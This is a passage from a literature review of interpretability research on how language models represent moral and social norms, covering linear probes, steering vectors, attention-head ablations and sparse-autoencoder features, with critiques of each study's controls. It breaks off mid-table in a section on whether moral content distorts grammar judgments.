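If a model had only a general detector for moral content, probes for different foundations would all yield the same direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in three base models from the OLMo family, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Six probes, one for each foundation including liberty, were trained to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. Each was fitted on 32 pairs of sentences and tested on eight. All six reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but with only 16 test sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

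The angles between the probes are more informative. In the layers of OLMo-2 1B where the directions were stable, their average cosine similarity was between 0.23 and 0.27, and the figures were similar for the larger model. So the six directions are mostly distinct but partly overlap.

Reblitz-Richardson argues that the part the moral directions share is specific to morality. Six non-moral probes, for sentiment, formality of style, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, had an average similarity of only 0.013 to one another. But the six moral concepts belong to one family, whereas there is no reason to expect tense and sentiment to have much in common. A fairer comparison would use six related non-moral concepts, such as six unpleasant emotions. The 0.013 average also doesn't measure how similar the grammaticality direction is to the moral ones.

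The directions do not fall into the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts. Reblitz-Richardson most often found care paired with sanctity, but the statistical test could not have confirmed the predicted grouping, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. Yu and colleagues found that loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models and that sanctity stood apart in 12. Their claim that the separation between foundations supports the view that morality has several parts seems too strong, since directions for any five topics would probably be separable.

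Reblitz-Richardson also fitted probes on dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of a typical dilemma direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for foundations that the dilemma did not involve. The two foundations contributed about equally, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as a sign that the model represents the conflict rather than a verdict on it. But the probes were trained only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences. Because the nurse's choice was not labelled right or wrong, the probes could not have detected a verdict even if the model had one.

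### Directions from wrong to right

Two other studies contrast good conduct with bad, which is closer to acceptability. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1 sentences with the same opening but opposite endings. After "At the animal shelter", for example, the speaker either volunteers to help or ignores the animals' needs. One probe sorted the sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations. Its best accuracy was 65.6%, at layer 17, compared with 10% for random guessing if the classes were equally common.

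In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) separated the verdict on an action from the framing of the question. Each item described an action and asked whether it was acceptable, either under a stated rule or given its effects on the people involved. The correct answer was "acceptable" for half of the items in each framing, so framing does not help predict the verdict in this 2×2 design. Shi fitted one probe for the framing and one for the verdict in three instruction-tuned models. The table shows how strongly the scores along each direction correlate with the labels.

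| Model | Layer | Framing direction with framing | Framing direction with verdict | Verdict direction with verdict | Framing scores with verdict scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 of 28 | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

Both Qwen probes were 100% accurate on held-out items from the same collections. This rules out the models having only a single scale of strictness, from rules to permission. It is weaker evidence that the models themselves represent framing and verdict separately. The design makes framing and verdict independent, so any two accurate probes for them will have nearly uncorrelated scores.

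Moral acceptability is therefore linearly readable, at least on sentences like those used for fitting. The best evidence comes from Shi's verdict probe and the contrast between virtue and vice, because the other probes detect whether a sentence is about a moral topic, not whether the conduct is acceptable.

### Valence, word lists and common actions

Li and Kim could rule out string probability as the explanation for their grammar probes because they trained some of them on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A moral probe needs similar training examples to separate wrongness from at least three other properties. Wrong acts tend to be unpleasant to read about, their descriptions tend to contain words such as "steal" and "cruel", and they are less common than everyday acts such as greeting a friend.

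**Valence** is the hardest of these to exclude. Yu and colleagues measured the sentiment of their scenes with VADER, which scores text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), mainly by its words. Scenes of disloyalty averaged 0.21, and breaches of convention averaged 0.01. Yu and colleagues conclude that their moral directions are unlikely to reflect a shared negative valence. But VADER scored scenes of betrayal as positive on average, so it is not measuring how bad the events are. Comparing moral violations with breaches of convention is a better control, because both are bad. But breaches of convention are usually less bad, so a general scale of badness could still separate the two groups.

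Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part of the six moral directions could be a response to emotionally charged text of any kind. The study did not include the obvious control, a set of probes for pleasant and unpleasant content without moral significance. Cho and colleagues come closer to this control by comparing moral and economic good, as do Liga and colleagues by controlling for other norms and for the word "morally".

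A more direct test would use examples that separate wrongness from negative valence. Researchers could fit a probe on wrongs with pleasant results, such as a flattering lie that cheers someone up, and on blameless misfortunes, such as a flood. If the probe still classified ordinary thefts as wrong and ordinary kindnesses as right, it would not be relying on valence.

Word choice is a particular problem for the virtue and vice sentences, because a probe could classify them by recognising individual words. Hu, Zeng and colleagues built the sentences from dictionaries of moral vocabulary, so every virtuous ending contains a word such as "compassion" and every bad one a word such as "apathy". In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson's probes classified at least 15 of the 16 test sentences correctly at the first layer, where the model has had little chance to combine words into meaning. This also suggests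 that much of what the probes detect comes from single words, even though the sentence pairs had passed an automatic check for keywords.

Shi made the most direct comparison, but for framing rather than the verdict. On 32 newly written items, two classifiers trained on the words of the original items got 16 and 14 right, no better than guessing. The probe got 19 right, so it had learned something beyond the wording of its training items. A simple detector for a short list of keywords that Shi had specified by hand got 24 right.

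The work on BERT is still the best evidence that individual words alone don't explain the results. The direction widely separates "killing time" from "killing people", even though they share their most important word, "killing". The pairs in which someone shoots at a paper target or at a person show a similar pattern. Schramowski and colleagues do not report how well a word list would have done on those pairs, and "person" after "shot a gun at" is a fairly strong cue.

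**How common an action is** has received the least attention. BERT's scores suggest that it isn't the whole explanation, because "eating meat" is far more common than "stealing" and both scored −0.6. But nobody in these studies tested commonness the way Li and Kim tested string probability, which would mean fitting a probe on rare good acts, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, and common wrongs, such as lying about why one is late. A probe that relied on commonness would then get common good acts and rare wrongs backwards.

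Moral acceptability therefore does much worse than grammaticality on the second test. The moral probes may well detect something beyond valence, vocabulary and frequency, but these studies do not show that they do.

### Transfer between kinds of text and between languages

Li and Kim showed that a probe for one kind of grammatical error often detects another. A similar test for morality would fit a probe on thefts and test it on betrayals. The modest similarity between Reblitz-Richardson's six directions suggests that this would work to some extent, but this similarity is only indirect evidence.

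The evidence on transfer between kinds of text is better. Probes fitted on plain single sentences ranked dilemmas above their matched neutral sentences in more than 95% of pairs for every foundation. But the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance when they had to classify each text separately. Scores shifted between plain sentences and stories, so the boundary fitted on plain sentences no longer worked. String probability also works better for comparing pairs than for judging single sentences.

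Changing the source of the examples changed the directions a good deal. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions from 30 of the psychologists' original scenes. The cosine similarity between the two sets ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would be much closer to 0, so the two sets have something in common, but the two directions meant to represent respect for authority are nearly perpendicular.

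Hu, Zeng and colleagues tested transfer between English and Chinese. They fitted a probe in each language for each of the ten virtues and vices and tested it in the other language. Only violations of sanctity, such as defilement, transferred well in both directions. Transfer was poor both ways for unfairness, loyalty and disrespect for authority. For the remaining six, it depended on the direction:

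- Chinese probes worked better on English than the reverse for both care classes, for fairness and for disloyalty. The difference was about 28 percentage points for care and 29 for disloyalty.
- English probes worked better on Chinese than the reverse for respect for sanctity, by about 30 points, and for respect for authority, by about 22.

Hu, Zeng and colleagues explain the differences by culture. They suggest that the Chinese sentences about care draw on the Confucian idea of *ren*, or benevolence, which is broader than avoiding harm and so includes the English idea. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that one set of sentences may have more varied examples than the other, which would make its probes more general. The sets come from separate Chinese and English dictionaries, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the sentences without large-scale checking by people.

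Successful transfer partly addresses the problem of word lists, because a probe that had memorised English words would be useless on Chinese ones. But a multilingual model may represent "compassion" and its Chinese translation in nearly the same way, in which case a probe for the word would transfer too.

Probes for moral acceptability thus generalise only partly. Grammar probes also generalised only partly across languages, but there was much stronger evidence that they generalise within English.

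### Steering moral judgments

Interventions are the one area where there is more evidence on morality than on grammar. Several researchers have changed models' moral judgments by steering, though it is less clear that the steering changed only those judgments. Neither Li and Kim nor Wang and colleagues tried to steer general grammaticality.

Hu, Zeng and colleagues report the largest effects. They steered Llama-3.1 along the difference-of-means direction from vice to virtue while it continued neutral openings. GPT-5 judged more than 85% of the continuations virtuous at the strongest positive setting and fewer than 20% at the strongest negative setting. One opening described an injured bird that had fallen from a tree. The unsteered model wrote that this was a sign of something wrong, while the model steered towards care wrote that a little girl picked the bird up to help it.

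The steered text is kinder, but it is also more cheerful. In another example, steering changed a coach's words to a defeated team from calling them "losers" to telling them to work together. Steering towards positive sentiment might have done the same. Steering also affected the model's internal state beyond the intended target. Steering towards fairness or loyalty raised the probe's reading for respect for authority, and steering towards any foundation lowered the reading for defilement. A general direction from bad to good would produce this pattern.

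Yu and colleagues tested whether adding their directions to a model's hidden states changed its answers to a questionnaire about moral values, scored from 1 to 5. They varied the size of the added vector up to a fifth of the typical size of a hidden state. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the rating for the foundation rose roughly in proportion to the strength of steering. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slope implies a rise of about 0.3 points at the maximum strength. Steering lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the ten sparse features closest to the original direction had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself.

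The 68 successes are weaker evidence than they seem. Small changes to a network usually have roughly proportional effects, and for each combination, Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the steepest reliable rise. A random direction might often have passed too, given dozens of layers to choose from, and they do not report trying one.

Shi compared the framing direction with random ones and found that steering along it moved the models' answers about 2.3 times as far. Shi measured the answer as the log odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable". Among Qwen's items for which "acceptable" was correct, steering along the framing direction raised the log odds by 2.24, which multiplies the odds by about nine. Steering against the verdict direction lowered them by 1.11, which divides the odds by about three. At the same strength, the direction that best predicted the verdict therefore had about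 half as much influence on it as the framing direction. Both directions affect the answer, even though the probe scores made them look independent.

Shi uses ten *conflict pairs* to try to show that the framing direction does more than push the model towards "acceptable". In each pair, the same scenario has opposite correct answers depending on whether the question is about a rule or about consequences. Steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule questions from four to seven out of ten. It changed none of the answers to the consequence questions, eight of which were already correct. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers of both kinds. But steering also raised the odds of "acceptable" on the consequence questions, and the model may just have been too confident there for its answers to flip. Three changed answers are too few to decide between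 these explanations, and Shi treats them as suggestive.

Steering can also change how much a model's moral judgments depend on the circumstances of an action. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details to dilemmas, such as making anonymous hostages the reader's family. Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break a moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a direction for such details increased this shift, and subtracting the direction cancelled it. Steering also lowered scores on other tests by 1 to 3 points.

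Shi also removed the framing and verdict directions from one layer of Qwen, but this ablation had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Shi suggests, or it may reach its verdicts mainly through a different mechanism. Steering along these directions can change a moral judgment, but that doesn't show that the model normally relies on them to make one.

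## Whether manners, prudence and morality share one mechanism

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people use the same mental process to judge a theft as to judge a breach of manners. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg thought that young children don't distinguish between the two, because they understand wrongness as little more than what adults punish. Elliot Turiel doubted this and devised a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. A child hears a story in which, for example, one pupil pushes another off a swing. The experimenter asks whether this was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the principal allowed it or if it happened in another country. By age four, most children distinguish moral wrongs such as pushing from breaches of convention such as chewing gum in class. Turiel concluded that morality,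 which he tied to harm, justice and rights, forms a separate domain early in childhood.

Different groups draw the boundary between manners and morality in different places. Richard Shweder's team found that orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar considered it a serious moral wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Americans in Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel's side replied that the Hindu participants believed eating the chicken would deny the father's soul salvation, so they too were condemning a harm. Jonathan Haidt then asked people about acts with no obvious victim, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. In both Brazil and the United States, poorer participants were more likely than richer ones to treat such acts as moral wrongs. In later studies of wrongs committed by adults, such as whipping and slavery, people's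 answers departed from Turiel's pattern, although critics dispute the methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether Turiel's test identifies moral judgments is still an open question.

The rival view is that people have one general capacity for judging conduct and that morality is one of its uses. Haidt's theory, in which moral verdicts are mostly quick intuitions, is one example. Another is *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012), which proposes innate mechanisms for acquiring and applying norms, whether the norms concern funerals, clothing or killing. It defines a norm as a rule that people want to follow for its own sake, even without a law behind it, and whose violation provokes anger and blame. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys work that has led many researchers to deny that moral judgment is a distinctive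 kind of judgment.

Prudence does not fit neatly on either side. Someone who forgets to check a tent before a camping trip is foolish, but breaks no rule that others would punish. If a language model used the same components to judge this mistake and a theft, the mechanism would be broader than the one Sripada and Stich describe.

A language model learns from text and has no experience of being hurt, so experiments on models cannot settle the dispute about children. But researchers can examine a model's internals directly, in ways they cannot examine a child's brain. Liga and colleagues did this in November 2026 with 14 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the models are instruction-tuned.

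### Moral content, any norm, or the word "morally"

Suppose that copying the output of one attention head changes how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". It is tempting to call this a moral head. But the prompt concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally", and the head could be responding to any of these. Each possibility makes a different prediction:

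- If the head responds to moral content, it should matter more for cruelty to a child than for rudeness to a host, with or without the word "morally".
- If it responds to norms in general, it should matter equally for cruelty and rudeness, and less for a good or bad harvest, where nobody's conduct is at issue.
- If it responds to the word, it should matter whenever the prompt ends in "morally", even when the subject is a harvest, and hardly at all otherwise.

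Neutral text is a poor control here because it usually lacks all three properties. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote the pairs introduced earlier, in which the better and worse versions differ by only one to three tokens. The table shows one pair of each kind.

| Kind of pair | Pairs kept | Better version | Change in the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child at the playground | "Mocking" instead of "Comforting" |
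| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | "Forgetting" instead of "Inspecting" |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | "Avoiding" instead of "Greeting" |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | "Hacking" instead of "Trimming" |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | "Trusting" instead of "Verifying" |
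| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain | "severe drought" instead of "steady rain" |

The moral pairs and the pairs about other norms use the same sentence templates and are similar in length and in the size and position of the edit. Before running any model on these pairs, Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible result.

Every phrase appears in two main frames. Both begin with two short sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tire bad. These sentences encourage the model to continue with an evaluative word. The phrase then ends either in "is morally" or just in "is", so the only difference between the frames is the cue word. The model's answer is a score based on 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and 14 negative ones, such as "wrong" and "foolish":

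S = P(positive words) − P(negative words)

The gap, S(better version) − S(worse version), measures how strongly the model prefers the better version.

### One moral pair and one etiquette pair

The crying child and the party host can illustrate the method, with invented numbers. The researchers first run the model on "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and store the output of every attention head. They then run it on the version with "Mocking", which scores −0.40. Next, they run the mocking version again, but with one head's output copied from the comforting version. The score rises to −0.34, so this head has an effect of 0.06. They repeat this for every head (Llama-3.2-1B has 512), and then do the same with greeting and avoiding the host.

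Suppose that the absolute effects of all the heads add up to 3.0 for the child and 1.5 for the host. Ten heads of special interest account for 0.30 of the first total and 0.15 of the second. They look twice as important for the moral pair, but so does the average head. Liga and colleagues therefore compare shares:

share of a head = |effect of that head| / sum of |effects| of all heads

The ten heads' share is 10% in both cases, so the moral-to-etiquette ratio is 1. A ratio well above 1 would mean they specialise in morality.

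Without this correction, most of a model's attention heads can appear to be specific to morality. In an initial search, Liga and colleagues compared 73 older moral pairs with 32 neutral ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs. But the neutral pairs also had different endings and answer words. When they compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the average head's effect was only 3% larger on the moral pairs.

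Liga and colleagues then tested the ten heads in each model that had shown the largest difference in the initial search. This choice should have favoured the moral explanation, since these heads had looked most relevant to morality.

### The same heads for every standard

Across the 14 models, the ten heads' share for moral pairs was 1.00 times their share for pairs about other norms when the prompt contained "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07), and 0.90 times without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful specialisation. Compared with etiquette pairs alone, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.94, but these are based on at most 18 etiquette pairs.

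The cue word cannot explain the result either, because without it the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. The result closest to a moral preference was a ratio of 1.12, when the prompt ended in "morally" but had no opening sentences about the beach and the tire. Replacing "morally" with "socially" lowered the ratio only to 1.08.

Copying a head's output shows that the head can change the answer, but not that the model depends on that head. To test whether it does, Liga and colleagues replaced the ten heads' output with its average over all prompts. This removed a median of 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms when the cue word was present, and 18% and 21% when it was absent. In 10 of the 14 models, replacing these heads removed more of the gap on moral pairs than replacing any of 20 random sets of ten heads.

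The researchers repeated the ablation on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions labelled acceptable (such as training an enormous dog to shake hands) or unacceptable (such as smothering a baby). Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between the two classes by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. This test has no etiquette scenarios, so it can't show whether manners and morality share a mechanism, but it does show that the heads matter for sentences the researchers did not write.

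The heads mattered less when the model did not have to answer with an evaluative word. Liga and colleagues showed both versions of a pair as options A and B and had the model complete "I choose Option". Removing the ten heads still reduced the preference for the better option by a median of 24% on moral pairs and 21% on the others. But in only six or seven of the 14 models did this reduce the preference more than removing any of the random sets of heads. The ten heads may therefore partly serve to turn a judgment into words like "good" and "wrong", a task common to all the standards.

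Liga and colleagues also steered the models with a difference-of-means direction, which they computed from half of the pairs, using only non-moral norms, and added about three quarters of the way through the network. In all 14 models, this raised the scores of moral, other normative and descriptive phrases by 40 to 240% of a pair's gap. Directions computed from moral pairs and from other norms were similar, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94.

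A direction derived from examples about tents, parties and hedges changes verdicts on cruelty. But it raised the scores for both mocking and comforting the child. Anything that made words like "good" more likely would do the same, so the experiments on attention heads are better evidence of a shared mechanism for judging.

### Good or bad for someone

The ten heads had about a fifth more of the total effect on pairs about norms than on descriptive pairs, such as the one about the harvest. They may specialise in judging conduct, which would justify calling them "normative". But they may instead respond to people doing something, since all the norm phrases describe that and the descriptive phrases are all about things.

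To separate these explanations, Liga and colleagues wrote further pairs such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair". These pairs describe something good or bad happening to a person, but losing a raffle violates no norm. They kept 58 of these pairs, which three language models had checked in place of human annotators.

Without the cue word, the heads' share was the same for pairs about luck as for pairs about norms (a ratio of 1.00), and 1.22 times their share for pairs about things. The whole difference was therefore between people and things, not between conduct and luck. When the prompt ended in "morally", the share for pairs about luck was about halfway between the shares for the other two kinds, so part of the difference may depend on conduct in that case.

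"Evaluative" is therefore a better label than "normative", though Liga and colleagues use both. One would expect a ratio of 1.00 if models had a mechanism for norms of every kind, as Sripada and Stich propose for people, but also if they had only a mechanism for valence and used it for thefts, rude guests and lost raffles alike. The raffle results favour the second explanation. They also make it more likely that the moral probes and steering directions in other studies rely partly on valence, which those studies could not rule out.

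### Features that detect the word "morally"

The cue word did explain the results for another kind of component. Liga and colleagues examined 14 sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into learned features. In each, between 37 and 222 features distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones, and far fewer distinguished moral prompts from those about other norms. Because the cue word explains these results, they don't show that most of the features represent norms in general.

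That conclusion was wrong because the features were responding to the last word of the prompt. The prompts about morality and other norms all ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in phrases like "is typically". When Liga and colleagues swapped the last words and tested Llama-3.2-1B, the features' average activation rose from 0.001 to 0.096 on neutral prompts ending in "morally" and fell from 0.150 to 0.007 on moral prompts ending in "typically".

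The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 autoencoders. On phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", the features were 70 to 99% as active as on moral phrases with the same ending. Without the cue, their activity on moral phrases fell to 1 to 33% of its former level. They responded about four fifths as strongly to "ethically", half as strongly to "socially" and a third as strongly to "logically". Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" barely activated them, so they mainly detect a word at the position where the researchers read the hidden state.

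Comparing prompts that end in "is morally" with neutral sentences could lead to the same mistake. Researchers could avoid it by keeping the wording the same and changing only the act, or by removing "is morally" and checking whether the supposed moral component still responds.

Models may still have features for moral content despite these results. The autoencoders reconstructed whole prompts fairly well but captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they could easily have missed such features. A smaller group of features, chosen for distinguishing moral pairs from pairs about other norms, did respond mainly to moral content in 11 of the 14 autoencoders.

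### Information about which standard applies

A model can use the same components to judge cruelty and rudeness and still represent the difference between them. Liga and colleagues gave models five examples, then asked them to complete sentences such as "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party is a matter of" with one of five standards. The standard each model rated most probable matched the annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time, depending on the model, while guessing would give 20%.

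The models also encode this information when the prompt doesn't require it. A linear classifier identified the standard from the output of the ten heads with a median accuracy of 83%. It did equally well on ten random heads, so the information is widespread. The ten heads can carry information about the standard without mattering more for one standard than for another.

Topic might explain part of this success, since moral pairs mention strangers and stealing more often than pairs about prudence do. Liga and colleagues therefore compared driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt with driving off without fastening your own. The scenario and nearly all the words are the same, but only the first puts someone else at risk. Across 23 such comparisons, a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version 90% of the time. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and frame, the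 preference for the better version in the models' answers was also stronger when someone else would suffer the harm, and in none was it weaker.

To test whether this information affects verdicts, the researchers used a method that estimates from a middle layer which words the model is about to produce. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, they used it to find a direction for moral words, then removed that direction or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, this reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11%, while the gap on other pairs shrank less or not at all. Models therefore seem to have a small mechanism specific to morality in addition to the larger shared one. The comparison of the two mechanisms' sizes is rough, because removing one direction from one layer is a smaller intervention than removing ten heads.

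This helps reconcile the shared heads with earlier evidence of separate moral directions. Yu and colleagues contrasted moral violations with breaches of convention, which cancels whatever cruelty and bad manners have in common, so their directions would leave out a shared evaluation signal, however strong. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral sentences with neutral ones, which keeps that signal. The component those six moral directions share could therefore be general evaluation rather than anything specific to morality.

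These experiments don't test Turiel's own criteria. A researcher could do so by adding "The teacher allows it" to a story about hitting and to one about using the teacher's first name. If the model represents the distinction as Turiel described it, the added sentence should change its judgment of using the first name much more than its judgment of hitting, and probes at successive layers might show where the two judgments diverge. However, models could have learned this pattern from people's descriptions of it.

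### Norms that depend on the setting

Etiquette is only a small part of the study by Liga and colleagues, and none of its pairs varies the setting. Greeting the host, for example, is polite at nearly any party. Many other manners depend on the place. Americans rated reading as very appropriate in class but much less so on a sidewalk. To judge such cases, a model has to combine the act with its setting, and a probe that only detects words like "greeting" and "avoiding" would fail.

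Privacy is the best-studied example inside models. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, start from the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately. In their example, Steve can appropriately tell his close friend Nancy about his struggles with his sexual orientation, but Nancy violates his privacy if she tells Bob. They wrote 500 pairs that keep the person and the information constant but change who receives it and on what terms, and fitted probes in four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

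A probe fitted on these invented pairs also worked on an existing privacy test, with an AUC of up to 0.84. On the same test, the first principal component did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.43, while the first three components together reached 0.77. The successful probe is a logistic regression, which scores a hidden state along one direction, so these results don't support Wang, Xiong and Shu's conclusion that no single direction captures privacy norms. They show only that the probe's direction is not the one along which the differences within the pairs vary most.

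They also found separate sets of directions for the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing. A classifier using the directions for one of these factors identified that factor's five possible values almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the other two factors. This shows that the models represent the facts on which a privacy norm depends, but not how they combine those facts into a verdict, since a model can represent that Bob is the recipient without representing that Bob shouldn't receive the information.

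Steering results suggest that the factors interact. Adding the directions for all three together reduced leaks of private information in role-play scenarios from 42.5% to 5%, while adding only one of them made leaks more common. If each direction independently made the model more discreet, adding one alone should have reduced leaks slightly.

### How well models know what is appropriate

Most of the evidence on social appropriateness comes from models' answers, not their hidden states. Strimling and colleagues found that models predicted average ratings in the United States better than most individual people did. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) extended the comparison to 90 societies. More than 25,000 people had rated 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations.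 GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated the average rating in each society.

All four models underestimated how much societies differ. The spread of their estimates across societies was on average 43 to 49% of the real spread. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive, with a correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies of 0.23 to 0.33 for a typical scenario. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour.

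A tendency to avoid extreme ratings cannot explain this, since within each society the models' ratings were more spread out than people's. Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic.

When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States came second. But the actual American ratings ranked only between fourth and 24th closest among the 90 societies. The default thus reflects the models' estimates of American norms, which differ somewhat from the actual norms. A probe fitted on English sentences that name no country may well pick up this default. One could test this by naming different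 societies in the prompt and checking whether the probe's scores change as people's ratings do.

Ratings of moral and social acceptability are hard to separate in many datasets. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of 450 everyday violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. People rated 78% of the situations as socially inappropriate and 73% as morally wrong, so at least 51% were rated as both. A probe trained on such examples could easily confuse the two. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came close to people's ratings, while three open-weight models overestimated how wrong the situations were and Claude Opus 4.5 underestimated it.

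The models were worse at predicting what happens after a violation. People expected strangers to do nothing in about 60% of cases, and close friends or relatives in 22%. Models predicted too much gossip and confrontation, and their agreement with people declined as the observer became more distant. A model can thus predict well which acts people disapprove of without accurately predicting how they enforce that disapproval. Sripada and Stich treat blame and punishment as part of what distinguishes norms from other rules.

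### Norms that a model has never seen

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading the Room* that an agent needs to work out from people's behaviour which norms a particular group enforces, an ability they call normative competence. In their view, knowing many existing norms is not enough, because groups have countless norms, which change quickly and are often arbitrary. To separate normative competence from knowledge acquired in training, they invented 48 "silly" norms, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble".

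In their experiment, a newcomer joins two other AI agents who are discussing difficult exam questions. The other agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer follows their unstated norm, and otherwise reply "No response." Newcomers who could only look back at the last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the norm, even when they ran on a frontier model. Adding a separate component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages helped considerably, but the results varied widely with the model and the kind of norm.

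The newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced. When the real norm was to include a particular symbol, one learned description also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Agents that followed norms better tended to copy more of these irrelevant habits, and they continued even when copying was penalised. Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models imitate well but do not identify which behaviour is normative.

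That conclusion may be too broad, because inserting a symbol into an exam answer is very different from everyday manners. *LoSoNA* (2026) uses more lifelike material. A model reads a group chat and writes the next message, and a judge checks whether the message fits a local norm not stated in the prompt. Only some prompts hint that such a norm exists, so the test can help separate failing to notice a norm from failing to follow it.

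Silly norms would be useful for probing, though, because "brimble" is neither pleasant nor cruel in itself. Researchers could teach a model the rule through examples, then measure whether messages that break it score lower along a direction fitted on ordinary wrongs and breaches of manners. Messages from a group without the rule would serve as a control. If scores fell only where the group enforced the rule, the direction would respond to norms as such. If they did not fall, valence would more likely explain why cruelty, bad manners and lost raffles share heads and directions.

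## Whether moral content distorts judgments of grammar

Liga and colleagues found shared attention heads for judging conduct, but they did not test grammar. Grammar is a harder test of sharing because whether a sentence is well formed does not depend on whether the act it reports is kind or cruel. If a model's grammar ratings still depend on the act, the two kinds of acceptability must overlap somewhere. Cho and colleagues looked for this dependence by having models rate the same sentences for both kinds of acceptability.

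### Kind and cruel acts, well and badly written

The 68 sentences describe 17 acts: seven good, seven bad and three neutral, such as taking the elevator. Each act appears in four versions, from correct to badly garbled. People rated "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" 8.88 for grammar and 9.05 for morality. For "I donating my kidney save a stranger's life", the grammar rating fell to −3.71 but the moral rating stayed high, at 9.53. Garbling the sentence about counterfeit medicine lowered its grammar rating from 8.21 to −5.44 but left its moral rating at about −8. Across all 68 sentences, the correlation between people's two ratings was only 0.05.

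Many models did not rate grammar independently of morality. The correlation between their moral and grammatical ratings was 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.39 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.33 for Gemma-2-9B. Cho and colleagues saw the effect mostly in open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and not in large closed models.

Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings depended on moral content as well as grammar, but grammar had almost no effect on its moral ratings. The moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's moral ratings and about 0.05 with their grammar ratings. The model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correct sentence, "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". It gave 9.29 to "I used my retirement saving to fund clean water projects in drought-stricken villages", which as printed contains a mistake ("saving" for "savings").

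To see whether the problem was limited to grammar, Cho and colleagues added objects of different prices to the 17 acts. For example, a nurse might wear a $25 Casio watch or a $7,500 Omega while the speaker donates a kidney. The table shows how closely the models' grammar and price ratings followed the correct standard, and how closely they followed people's moral ratings of the acts.

| Model | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with morality | Price ratings with actual price | Price ratings with morality |
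|---|---|---|---|---|
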